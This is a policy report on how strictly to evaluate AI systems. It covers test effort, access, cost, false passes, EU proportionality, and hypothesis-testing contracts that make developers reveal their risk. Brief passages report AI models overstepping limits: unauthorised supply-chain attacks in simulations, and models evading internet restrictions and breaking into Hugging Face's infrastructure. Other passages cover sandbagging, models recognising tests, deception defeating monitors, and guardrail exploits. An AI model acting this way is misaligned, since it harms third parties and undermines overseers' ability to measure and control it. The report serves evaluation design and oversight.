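# How strictly to evaluate which AI systems: letting developers choose a regime or assigning one by observable risk indicators

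## What evaluation stringency is and why it must be allocated

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured attempt to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Developers run such evaluations on their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes repeat or extend some of them. An evaluation can range from a few days of automated questions sent to a model over the internet to months of investigation by specialists who read a company's internal records and interview its staff. Evaluation stringency is how demanding an evaluation is: the effort, access, independence and time it requires, and the evidence a system needs to pass.

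Evaluations cost money and delay releases, and few people know how to do them well. No regulator can put every system through the most demanding evaluation, so someone has to decide how strictly to evaluate each one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that one level of scrutiny for every purpose would either "hollow out audits where they must be strongest" or burden companies where a lighter check would do. The decision is hard because the developer usually knows more about the system than the regulator does and also bears the burden of a strict evaluation.

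### What evaluators test, and who they are

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from how it tends to behave (its propensities). Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies break-ins using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. The best single run by any of seven models released up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps on one range.

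A model that could do harm may never do it, so propensity tests put the model in a situation where it has the chance. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack goes through the outside code on which a target's software depends.)

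Evaluators also attack the safeguards around a model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters on its inputs and outputs. These safeguards often fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. Strong controls may make a model with alarming capabilities safe enough, but one that refuses every harmful request in a chat window may still do damage once a company connects it to other tools. Evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

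Developers do much of this testing themselves. Private evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, test some models by arrangement with the developer, and AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission a yearly outside audit from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verifiers, but it does not require developers to use them.

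### The parts of stringency

Two evaluations with the same name can differ greatly in how hard they are to pass. Much of the difference depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out what a model can do through better prompts, extra tools and more computation. In its cyber-range study, AISI gave models increasing budgets of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Moving from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the test. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI tested separately, was still improving when it reached the 100-million limit. Yet AISI caps another of its test suites at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. The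 cap makes sense for comparing models, but results obtained under it cannot rule out danger. A regulator that orders "a cyber evaluation" without setting the token budget therefore leaves much of the test's stringency undecided.

The number of trials matters because models behave differently from one trial to the next. If a system misbehaves in 1% of trials, an evaluator who runs 20 trials has an 82% chance of seeing no misbehavior. With 300 trials, that chance falls to 5%. AISI has released an open-source tool that keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

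Then there is access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three depths:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator retrain the model on custom data.
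- White-box access opens up the internal workings in full.

Querying alone can miss a lot because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but deeper access puts more of the company's secrets at risk. Information about the system also helps, because an evaluator who knows what went into the training data has a better idea where to look.

Most outside evaluators still have limited access, working through an external interface before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reveals little about how a company uses its models internally. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host "embedded" evaluators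 with access like an employee's.

Time limits what an evaluator can do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they mostly have to put off building new ones or repeating those that broke.

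Independence also comes in degrees. At the low end of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors only disclose their conflicts of interest. Higher up, staff who move between auditor and company must observe a cooling-off period, and higher still, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

Finally, stringency depends on the pass mark. Requiring developers to find no evidence of danger is lenient, because a superficial test can easily meet that standard. Requiring them to rule danger out is much stricter, and in 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not do so. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' published safety frameworks typically set no numerical risk threshold like those used in aviation or nuclear power. Without one, the pass mark is a judgement, often made by the company that wants to release the model.

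An evaluation regime combines these parts with the consequences of passing or failing. Brundage and colleagues have worked out four such regimes, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for auditing whole companies.

| Level | Duration | Access | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
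| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet |

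Auditors have already piloted AAL-1. The same group considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so the top half of the scale is still a subject of research.

### False passes and false alarms

A false pass is an unsafe system that the evaluation lets through, and a false alarm is a safe system that it stops or that ends up under a stricter regime than it needs. The public bears most of the harm from a false pass, while a false alarm mainly harms the developer and the people who would have used the system.

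Stringency affects how often an evaluation passes unsafe systems and how often it fails safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that unsafe systems misbehave in 5% of runs and safe ones in 1%, and the evaluator makes 100 runs. If the pass mark allows two bad runs, about 12% of unsafe systems pass and about 8% of safe ones fail. If it allows none, fewer than 1% of unsafe systems pass, but 63% of safe ones fail. Moving the pass mark lowers one error rate but raises the other, while adding runs can lower both. With 300 runs and seven bad ones allowed, each error rate is below 2%.

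That arithmetic holds only if the test measures the right thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Models have also underperformed on tests in experiments, a pattern known as sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, three hundred runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of how it behaves in real use. Repeating the same test won't correct that error, though better elicitation and deeper access can help.

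### What the developer knows

A developer knows what data it trained the model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. The regulator sees little of this. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator that can only query the finished model. That regulator has to infer compliance from the model's behaviour on a finite sample of cases, so it faces statistical uncertainty as well as missing information.

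Developers' knowledge of their own systems is incomplete, though. They cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system's risk type, meaning how likely it is to be unsafe given what its developer knows and the regulator does not, is therefore a belief the developer holds, and it can be wrong. Even a rule that got developers to reveal everything they know would not uncover risks they have failed to notice.

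Economists distinguish hidden knowledge from hidden effort. Hidden knowledge leads to adverse selection, where a market works badly because the less informed side cannot tell high-risk participants from low-risk ones. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (2025) traces this standard account to the economist George Akerlof. For example, two companies might submit similar-looking models for approval, but one knows that its internal testers got usable weapons advice out of an early version and that the fix was hasty. If neither has to disclose such things, the regulator receives much the same paperwork from both. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting competition, in which responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones make similar claims for less money.

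Hidden effort leads to moral hazard. Suppose a developer reports that its testers found no dangerous cyber capability. The report reads the same whether they spent two months and 100 million tokens per run on the search, or one afternoon. Even if the developer is hiding nothing about the model, it may not have looked very hard, and may have had good commercial reasons not to.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) expresses both problems in one formula, written for clients who hire AI agents. The result of a job is Z(θ, a), where θ is the agent's type, a is what the agent does, and Z includes chance. The client faces adverse selection if they cannot observe θ, and moral hazard if they cannot observe a. A regulator is in a similar position with a developer, and cannot tell from a bad result alone whether it came from a risky system, a careless developer or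 bad luck.

### Three ways to allocate stringency

The simplest rule is to put every system through the same evaluation regime. The regulator then needs no information about any particular system. It only needs to know roughly what share of systems is unsafe, and how bad a false pass is compared with a false alarm, to decide how strict the regime should be.

Under self-selection, the regulator publishes a menu of regimes, each with its own fee, reward or liability, and the developer chooses one. A company might choose between a long outside audit with limited liability afterwards and a short one with full liability. The regulator must know enough about how developers of different risk types would weigh the terms to write a menu from which they will choose differently, but it does not have to know which developers have the risky systems.

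Under assignment, developers don't choose their regime. The regime depends on risk indicators, which are observable features that stand in for risk, such as the amount of computation used in training or how a company uses the system. Kalkar and colleagues prefer indicators based on use. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and in their view perhaps only the screening needs an independent verifier. Charnock and colleagues instead suggest matching the depth of access to the increase in capability, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a step change. The regulator needs to be able to observe and verify any indicator it uses, and needs evidence that the indicator tracks risk.

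Ways of allocating stringency can be judged partly by whether they are incentive-compatible, a condition from mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A rule is incentive-compatible if each developer does best by choosing or reporting truthfully. Letting developers choose a regime fails this condition when the developer of a risky system gains by picking the light regime meant for safe ones, and the choices then carry no information. A single standard for all requires no choice or report from developers, so they have nothing to misreport. Assigning regimes by risk indicators also requires no choice, but a developer may be able to change an indicator or misreport it.

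The participation constraint requires that everyone the rule needs do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of a market in private AI regulators, applies it to the regulators themselves, who must do better than their outside option, the payoff from staying out, which the model sets at zero. A developer's outside option depends on the law. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can decline it. Where the law makes testing a condition of sale, the developer can sell in another country or keep the model for internal use. A model kept internal can still affect outsiders, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

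## How much evaluation a system warrants

Even a regulator that knew how likely each system was to be unsafe would have to decide how long to test it. Testing finds fewer new problems as it goes on, while each week costs about as much as the last, so eventually another week costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. That point comes later for a riskier system. Calculating how much later gives a benchmark for judging the rules a regulator could use when it doesn't know each system's risk.

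### The best length of an evaluation

Let s be the effort that goes into an evaluation, measured in weeks, and c the cost of a week. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, and H the harm, in money, that an unsafe system would do after release. The miss rate m(s) is the chance that an unsafe system passes after s weeks of testing. The regulator chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

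c·s + p·H·m(s)

The first part is the bill for the evaluation and the second is the expected harm from a false pass.

The simplest assumption about the miss rate is that each week of testing catches the same share of the dangers still hidden. That gives m(s) = exp(−k·s), where k measures how fast the tests work. If an unsafe system misbehaves in a fraction f of independent trials and the evaluator runs n trials a week, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in s weeks is (1 − f)^(n·s). For small f this is close to exp(−f·n·s), so k is roughly f·n. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) derives a similar curve for capability tests. In that model, the chance of overlooking that a system has crossed a chosen danger threshold falls exponentially with the tests' sensitivity, summed over every level of danger between the threshold and the system's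 true level.

More testing is worth its cost as long as k·p·H·exp(−k·s), the rate at which it reduces expected harm, is greater than c. Setting the two equal gives the best effort:

s* = ln(k·p·H / c) / k

If the logarithm is negative, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the best effort is zero.

In this example, k = 0.5 per week, so each week of evaluation catches about 39% of the remaining dangers. A week costs $100,000, and the harm is $1 billion.

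| Chance that the system is unsafe | Expected harm without testing | Best length of evaluation | Cost of evaluation | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 7.8 weeks | $780,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | 3.2 weeks | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | None | None | $100,000 |

Each tenfold drop in risk takes 4.6 weeks off the evaluation until nothing is left, which happens at a risk of 0.02%.

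No single standard suits all three systems. If every system is evaluated for 7.8 weeks, evaluating the safest one costs $780,000 and prevents at most $100,000 of expected harm. If every system is evaluated for 3.2 weeks, the riskiest one still carries $2 million of expected harm, ten times what would remain after 7.8 weeks.

A single standard performs worse when risky systems are rare. If one system in 100 has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the other 99 each have a 0.01% chance, the average chance is just under 0.02%, and the best single standard is no evaluation at all. The risky system is then released with an expected harm of $10 million. A $780,000 evaluation would have prevented nearly all of that harm, so a regulator who could identify the system would save about $9 million.

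### Where the formula is too simple

Nobody knows the harm, H, to within a factor of ten for the most serious risks. Because the warranted length of testing depends on the logarithm of H, a tenfold error changes it by the same 4.6 weeks. That is tolerable for a system that will get a long evaluation anyway, but for a low-risk system it can determine whether any evaluation is warranted. The system with a 0.01% chance of being unsafe warrants no testing if the harm is $1 billion, but 3.2 weeks if it is $10 billion.

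The formula also has no term for false alarms. Real evaluations stop some safe systems, and when unsafe systems are very rare, most systems that fail will be safe. So the formula overstates the value of testing low-risk systems.

A bigger problem is that misses may be correlated. The exponential curve assumes that each week of testing has the same chance of catching an unsafe system that earlier weeks missed. Suppose instead that one unsafe system in five recognises the tests and behaves well throughout, so that m(s) = 0.2 + 0.8·exp(−k·s). For the system with a 1% chance of being unsafe, the best evaluation length falls only from 7.8 weeks to 7.4. But the expected remaining harm rises from $200,000 to $2.2 million, and no amount of the same testing can bring it below $2 million.

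Returns to effort may also diminish more slowly than the exponential implies. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to recent models' success rate on hacking tasks. If the chance of detecting a danger grew this way, the miss rate would be m(s) = a − b·ln(s), with constants a and b, until it reached zero. The best effort would then be b·p·H/c, which is directly proportional to the risk. A system ten times as risky would warrant ten times the effort instead of an extra 4.6 weeks, and a single standard would fit even worse. However, the evidence for this curve comes only from cyber tasks, and AISI points to METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks do not show the same gains.

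### What a clean result can prove

How quickly tests expose an unsafe system depends on how often it misbehaves, and the worst failures may be very rare. A system that fails in a fraction f of trials has probability (1 − f)^n of completing n independent trials without a failure. That probability drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An evaluator who sees no failure in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

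Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a rate that low can matter, since a model that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail about 1,000 times in ten million requests.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The middle column below gives the number of trials needed to keep the chance of a false pass under 5%. The last column gives the number needed to meet a harder standard, which is to shift the odds a hundredfold from the stated failure rate towards a rate half as high.

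| Failure rate | Clean trials to keep false passes below 5% | Clean trials to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

How big a shift the evaluator needs depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With L = 100, the evidence has to cut the odds by a factor of 100 if they start even, and not at all if they start at 1 to 100. The second result matches the zero in the table of evaluation lengths, which was derived differently.

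Kaur then compares eight widely used test suites with these numbers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 12% chance of completing it without failing. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 81%. These failure rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measured ones. The largest suite is also a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge that does not try to provoke harm. But the suites are far too small to detect rare failures reliably, and better estimates are unlikely to change that.

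The true situation is probably worse, because the trials in a real test suite are not independent. Test writers produce many prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so a suite of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones.

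Testing by skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a red team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails, its campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. Someone has to test the team on a model already known to be dangerous to establish the 90% success rate, and that rate will be too high if the model under evaluation hides its abilities better.

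METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It does not report the length a model completes 99% of the time, because measuring that would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

How long an evaluation should last depends on how rare failures are. With 500 independent trials a week, a failure rate of 0.1% gives the k of 0.5 in the worked example, and a rate of 0.01% gives a k of 0.05. At the lower rate, the system with a 1% chance of being unsafe warrants 32 weeks of testing. The system with a 0.1% chance warrants none, down from three weeks, because the test is now too weak to be worth running. That system is no safer than before, so a regulator who reads "no evaluation needed" as "low risk" would be making a serious mistake.

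### What evaluations cost

Most published prices cover only the computation needed to run standard tests, and they vary widely between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in April 2025 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, costs thousands of dollars for some models, which strains the budgets of small academic groups.

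Measuring reliability makes evaluation more expensive because it requires repeated runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine tests of AI agents. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. A single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service test, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

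In AISI's tests, hacking attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000.

Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. Running nine current models on *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, cost $125,606. By simple division, an unsuccessful run cost about $57 and a successful one about $28. The benchmark doesn't test safety, but if dangerous-capability tests follow the same pattern, they will cost more when the model tries everything and fails, which is the reassuring result.

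People and materials can cost more than computation. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do a task so that it can measure how hard the task is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, about a request to build a harder cyber test from unpublished software flaws. Each flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Evaluators can spread that cost over many models, but only while the flaws stay secret.

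These figures don't cover the full cost of a safety evaluation, because they leave out the salaries of the people who design the tests and read the results, and the time of the developer's own staff. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for qualified evaluators (for example, people with a doctorate or three years of relevant work), adequate computing budgets and engineering support. It doesn't estimate what these cost, so the $100,000 a week in the worked example is a guess.

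The cost of delay is also missing, and it could outweigh everything else. In the worked example, if a week of evaluation costs more than $5 million, the best length of evaluation is zero, even for the system with a 1% chance of being unsafe. A developer that counts lost sales could easily reach that figure. It is less clear that a regulator should count them, because customers may wait or buy from a competitor, so society doesn't bear much of the developer's loss.

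Developers do seem very reluctant to delay releases. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a connection that they share with other testers and that limits how much they can run. Testing during training would take less time at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, favours testing during training because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it.

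### Proportionality in European law

EU law requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced, so a regulator in the European Union cannot simply demand the evaluation that a formula gives. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) examines what proportionality could mean for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of workshops held by the European AI Office, which supervises these models. Several co-authors work there but write in a personal capacity.

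An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues look for realistic conditions, a clear connection to a specific risk, and sound measurement. The test must also distinguish between models, which it cannot do if nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes money and intrusion, such as evaluators needing access to sensitive parts of a model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals.

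The three conditions can be shown on a chart of burden against effectiveness. Each evaluation method appears as a curve, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer samples and better or worse tools. Suitability rules out evaluations below a minimum level of effectiveness. Necessity rules out any evaluation if another is at least as effective and less burdensome. The remaining evaluations form the burden-effectiveness frontier, and balancing means choosing a point on that frontier.

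The formula for s* also picks a point on such a frontier, by converting everything into dollars. The looser legal test rules out only a clear imbalance, so several points may be lawful for the same model. It also weighs the burden against the developer's size and capacity, whereas the formula treats $100,000 the same whoever pays it. When no estimate of a model's risk exists yet, Mougan and colleagues would start from early risk indicators, such as its training data or expected number of users.

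The same principle now governs the Commission's own evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, requires the Commission to state what access it wants to a model and to request only access appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. That access can extend to everything the developer's employees can see. The regulation does not specify how much evaluators must learn from a test to justify such intrusive access.

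Mougan and colleagues try out their approach on one danger, that an attacker could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for it.

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the relevant pieces of code, with flaws that the test's designers have planted. It is cheap and easy to set up. A model that fails even with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
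- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. It can show where a model gets stuck. Evaluators have to set up several connected systems to run it.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and requires the model to find and exploit them from start to finish. Its results are statistically the strongest of the three, and it appears to be the most expensive.

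The article places all three methods on the frontier because each can reach some level of effectiveness with less burden than the other two. That is plausible, but the article gives no costs or error rates for the methods, so the ranking rests on its authors' judgement. A regulator could not use the ranking to show a court that CyberGym was worth its extra cost for a particular model.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to count as suitable, and that there is no agreed way to decide whether two evaluations are equally effective. That comparison is hard when each evaluation provides more information about different aspects of a risk. They also want research into making evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without losing information, and they ask people who build new tests to publish the burden those tests impose alongside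 the results. Even if all this were done, choosing a point on the frontier would still require a value judgement.

### Starting with cheap tests

A regulator can let early results determine how long an evaluation runs. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with quick tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and stopping if the model clearly fails them. If the results are unclear or point to higher risk, evaluators move on to realistic tasks with more time and better tools, until they are confident enough in their estimate. In the cyber case, that could mean running HonestCyberEval on every model and the other two only on models that do well on it.

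Screening systems with a cheap test first can save a lot of money, but the net benefit depends heavily on how often the test misses unsafe systems. Suppose 100 systems each have a 1% chance of being unsafe. Giving all of them the 7.8-week evaluation from the worked example costs $78 million. If a $10,000 screening test flags 95% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, about 21 systems go on to the full evaluation and the total cost falls to about $17 million, a saving of $61 million. The unsafe systems that the test misses add about $49 million of expected harm, which leaves a net gain of $12 million. If the test misses 10% of unsafe systems instead of 5%, the added harm is $98 million, which exceeds the saving.

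How a test was made cheaper affects what a failure on it shows. HonestCyberEval saves money by making the task easier, and a model that fails an easy version will probably fail the hard one. Cutting the token budget also saves money, but it makes the task harder, so a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's study were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

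Evaluators are also limited in how far they can shrink the more realistic tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects research in which question-and-answer tests ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation. For tests of agents, computation could be reduced by a factor of at most about 3.5. Keeping models in the right order is also easier than catching the one dangerous model among them.

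The European Commission's code of practice already includes a form of escalation for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points, for example after a certain amount of training, and examine the model more closely if the results warrant it. They must still complete a full risk assessment before release, but need not repeat earlier work that still applies. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance and in measurable terms.

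The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has qualified as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on lightweight tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any difference between the models that would materially raise it. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. The developer runs these comparisons itself, so the exemption depends on what it knows about both models and how thoroughly it has looked for differences.

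## How a menu can make developers reveal their risk

The safe-reference exemption in the European code of practice relies on what developers know about their own models. A regulator would like to use this knowledge without taking the developer's word for it.

If a light regime and a strict one differ only in stringency, every developer will choose the light one, and the choice will reveal nothing about risk. The choice is informative only if the light regime comes with a condition that developers of safer systems will accept and developers of riskier systems will not. Economists and statisticians have studied such conditions in research on principal-agent hypothesis testing, where the principal is a regulator and the agent is a company that wants approval for a product.

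### A costly test as a deterrent

The research began with a single test that costs money to take. *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2012) considers companies that gain from approval even if their product does harm, know more about the product than the regulator does, and must pay for the data in advance. Such a company risks the cost of the test for a chance of passing.

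*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. The regulator can make trials of ineffective drugs unprofitable again by cutting their pass rate to 0.5%.

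In general, bluffing loses money if a bad product's chance of passing is below the cost of the test divided by the value of approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator who commits to a test with this ratio as its significance level can screen out every company whose product looks undesirable before the trial. The level is about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval of a drug.

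The more a company stands to earn from approval, the stricter the test has to be. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with simplified versions of US drug rules, assuming trials that cost $50 million in total. If a drug needs two successful trials, a company that submits a placebo loses an average of $44 million when approval is worth $10 billion, but gains an average of $13 million when it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the company gains an average of $444 million even when approval is worth $10 billion.

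By the same arithmetic, the cost of an evaluation would deter few AI developers, because evaluations are cheap compared with what a leading system can earn. The 7.8-week evaluation in the earlier example cost $780,000 and missed about 2% of unsafe systems. A developer that knew its system was unsafe would still expect to gain from submitting it if a pass was worth more than about $39 million.

Deterrence also excludes only companies that are almost sure their product will fail. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) shows that a company will take a test only if it thinks the chance that its product is bad is no higher than a certain limit. In the example with the $100 million drug, that limit is 93%, so a company that gives its drug a one-in-ten chance of working will still apply unless it dislikes risk.

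The regulator can lower the limit by making the test stricter, but then it loses good products too. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies also choose how large a trial to run. A very strict pass mark keeps out some worthwhile products because their expected profit no longer covers the cost of the trial. A company whose product is worse than what is already on the market runs the smallest trial allowed, if it applies at all.

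Bates and colleagues also offer companies a menu. Each item is a formula that converts trial evidence into a licence that caps the company's profit. The regulator accepts any formula under which an ineffective drug earns, on average, no more than the cost of the trial. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that builds up over time. The paper's measure of evidence has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever reaching 10 for a bad product, and at most a 1-in-100 chance of reaching 100. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator can grant a licence worth $50 million at 10 and another worth $500 million at 100. A bad product will then earn at most $10 million on average, no more than the entry cost.

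These contracts make applying pointless for a company that knows its product is bad, but they do not set a stricter test for one that only suspects that it is.

### Contracts for developers who are unsure

In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) design a menu for companies that have only suspicions about whether their products work. The paper is about approval in general and uses drug trials as its running example. Applying the menu to AI, by replacing "ineffective" with "unsafe", is this report's interpretation.

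In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The developer has a private estimate, q, of the probability that it is bad. This is the developer's risk type. The regulator does not know any developer's q, or how common each value is. It publishes a menu of contracts, each with three terms:

- a pass threshold, τ, which sets how strict the test is;
- a reward, R, which the developer receives if the product passes;
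- a cost, C, which the developer pays in advance whatever the result.

The developer picks a contract or stays out. If it takes part, the test produces a p-value, which is the probability that a bad product would do at least as well as this one. The product passes if its p-value is no higher than the threshold τ. A bad product therefore passes with probability τ, so a lower threshold makes the test stricter. A good product passes with a higher probability, β(τ), called the power of the test. The regulator has to know β(τ) for every threshold.

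A developer of type q expects this payoff from a contract:

R·[q·τ + (1 − q)·β(τ)] − C

The part in square brackets is its chance of passing. Good products pass more often than bad ones, so the payoff falls as q rises. The payoff is linear in q, with slope −R·(β(τ) − τ).

A regulator who could see q would set a different threshold for each type. It might, for example, cap the share of passes that are false at 25%, and give each type the most lenient threshold that meets this condition:

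q·τ / [q·τ + (1 − q)·β(τ)] ≤ 0.25

Riskier types then get stricter tests. The regulator could instead minimise the total harm from false passes and false alarms.

The regulator can't see q, so it needs a separating menu, from which each type picks the contract designed for it. Such a menu is incentive-compatible. It must also meet the participation constraint, which means each type expects a payoff of at least zero from its own contract.

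The paper's main result, Theorem 1, describes every menu that meets both conditions. Let G(q) be type q's expected payoff from its own contract. When types form a continuous range and G is smooth, a menu separates the types if and only if G is strictly convex, decreasing and never negative.

A graph shows why. Each contract is a straight line sloping down, and each developer picks the line that is highest at its own q. The highest points form a curve that bends upwards. If every type prefers a different contract, the curve touches each line at only one point.

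The regulator can also work backwards from the curve. It draws any curve G of the right shape and takes the tangent at each type p. If the tangent has slope g, which is negative, the terms for that type are:

R = −g / (β(τ) − τ)

C = R·[p·τ + (1 − p)·β(τ)] − G(p)

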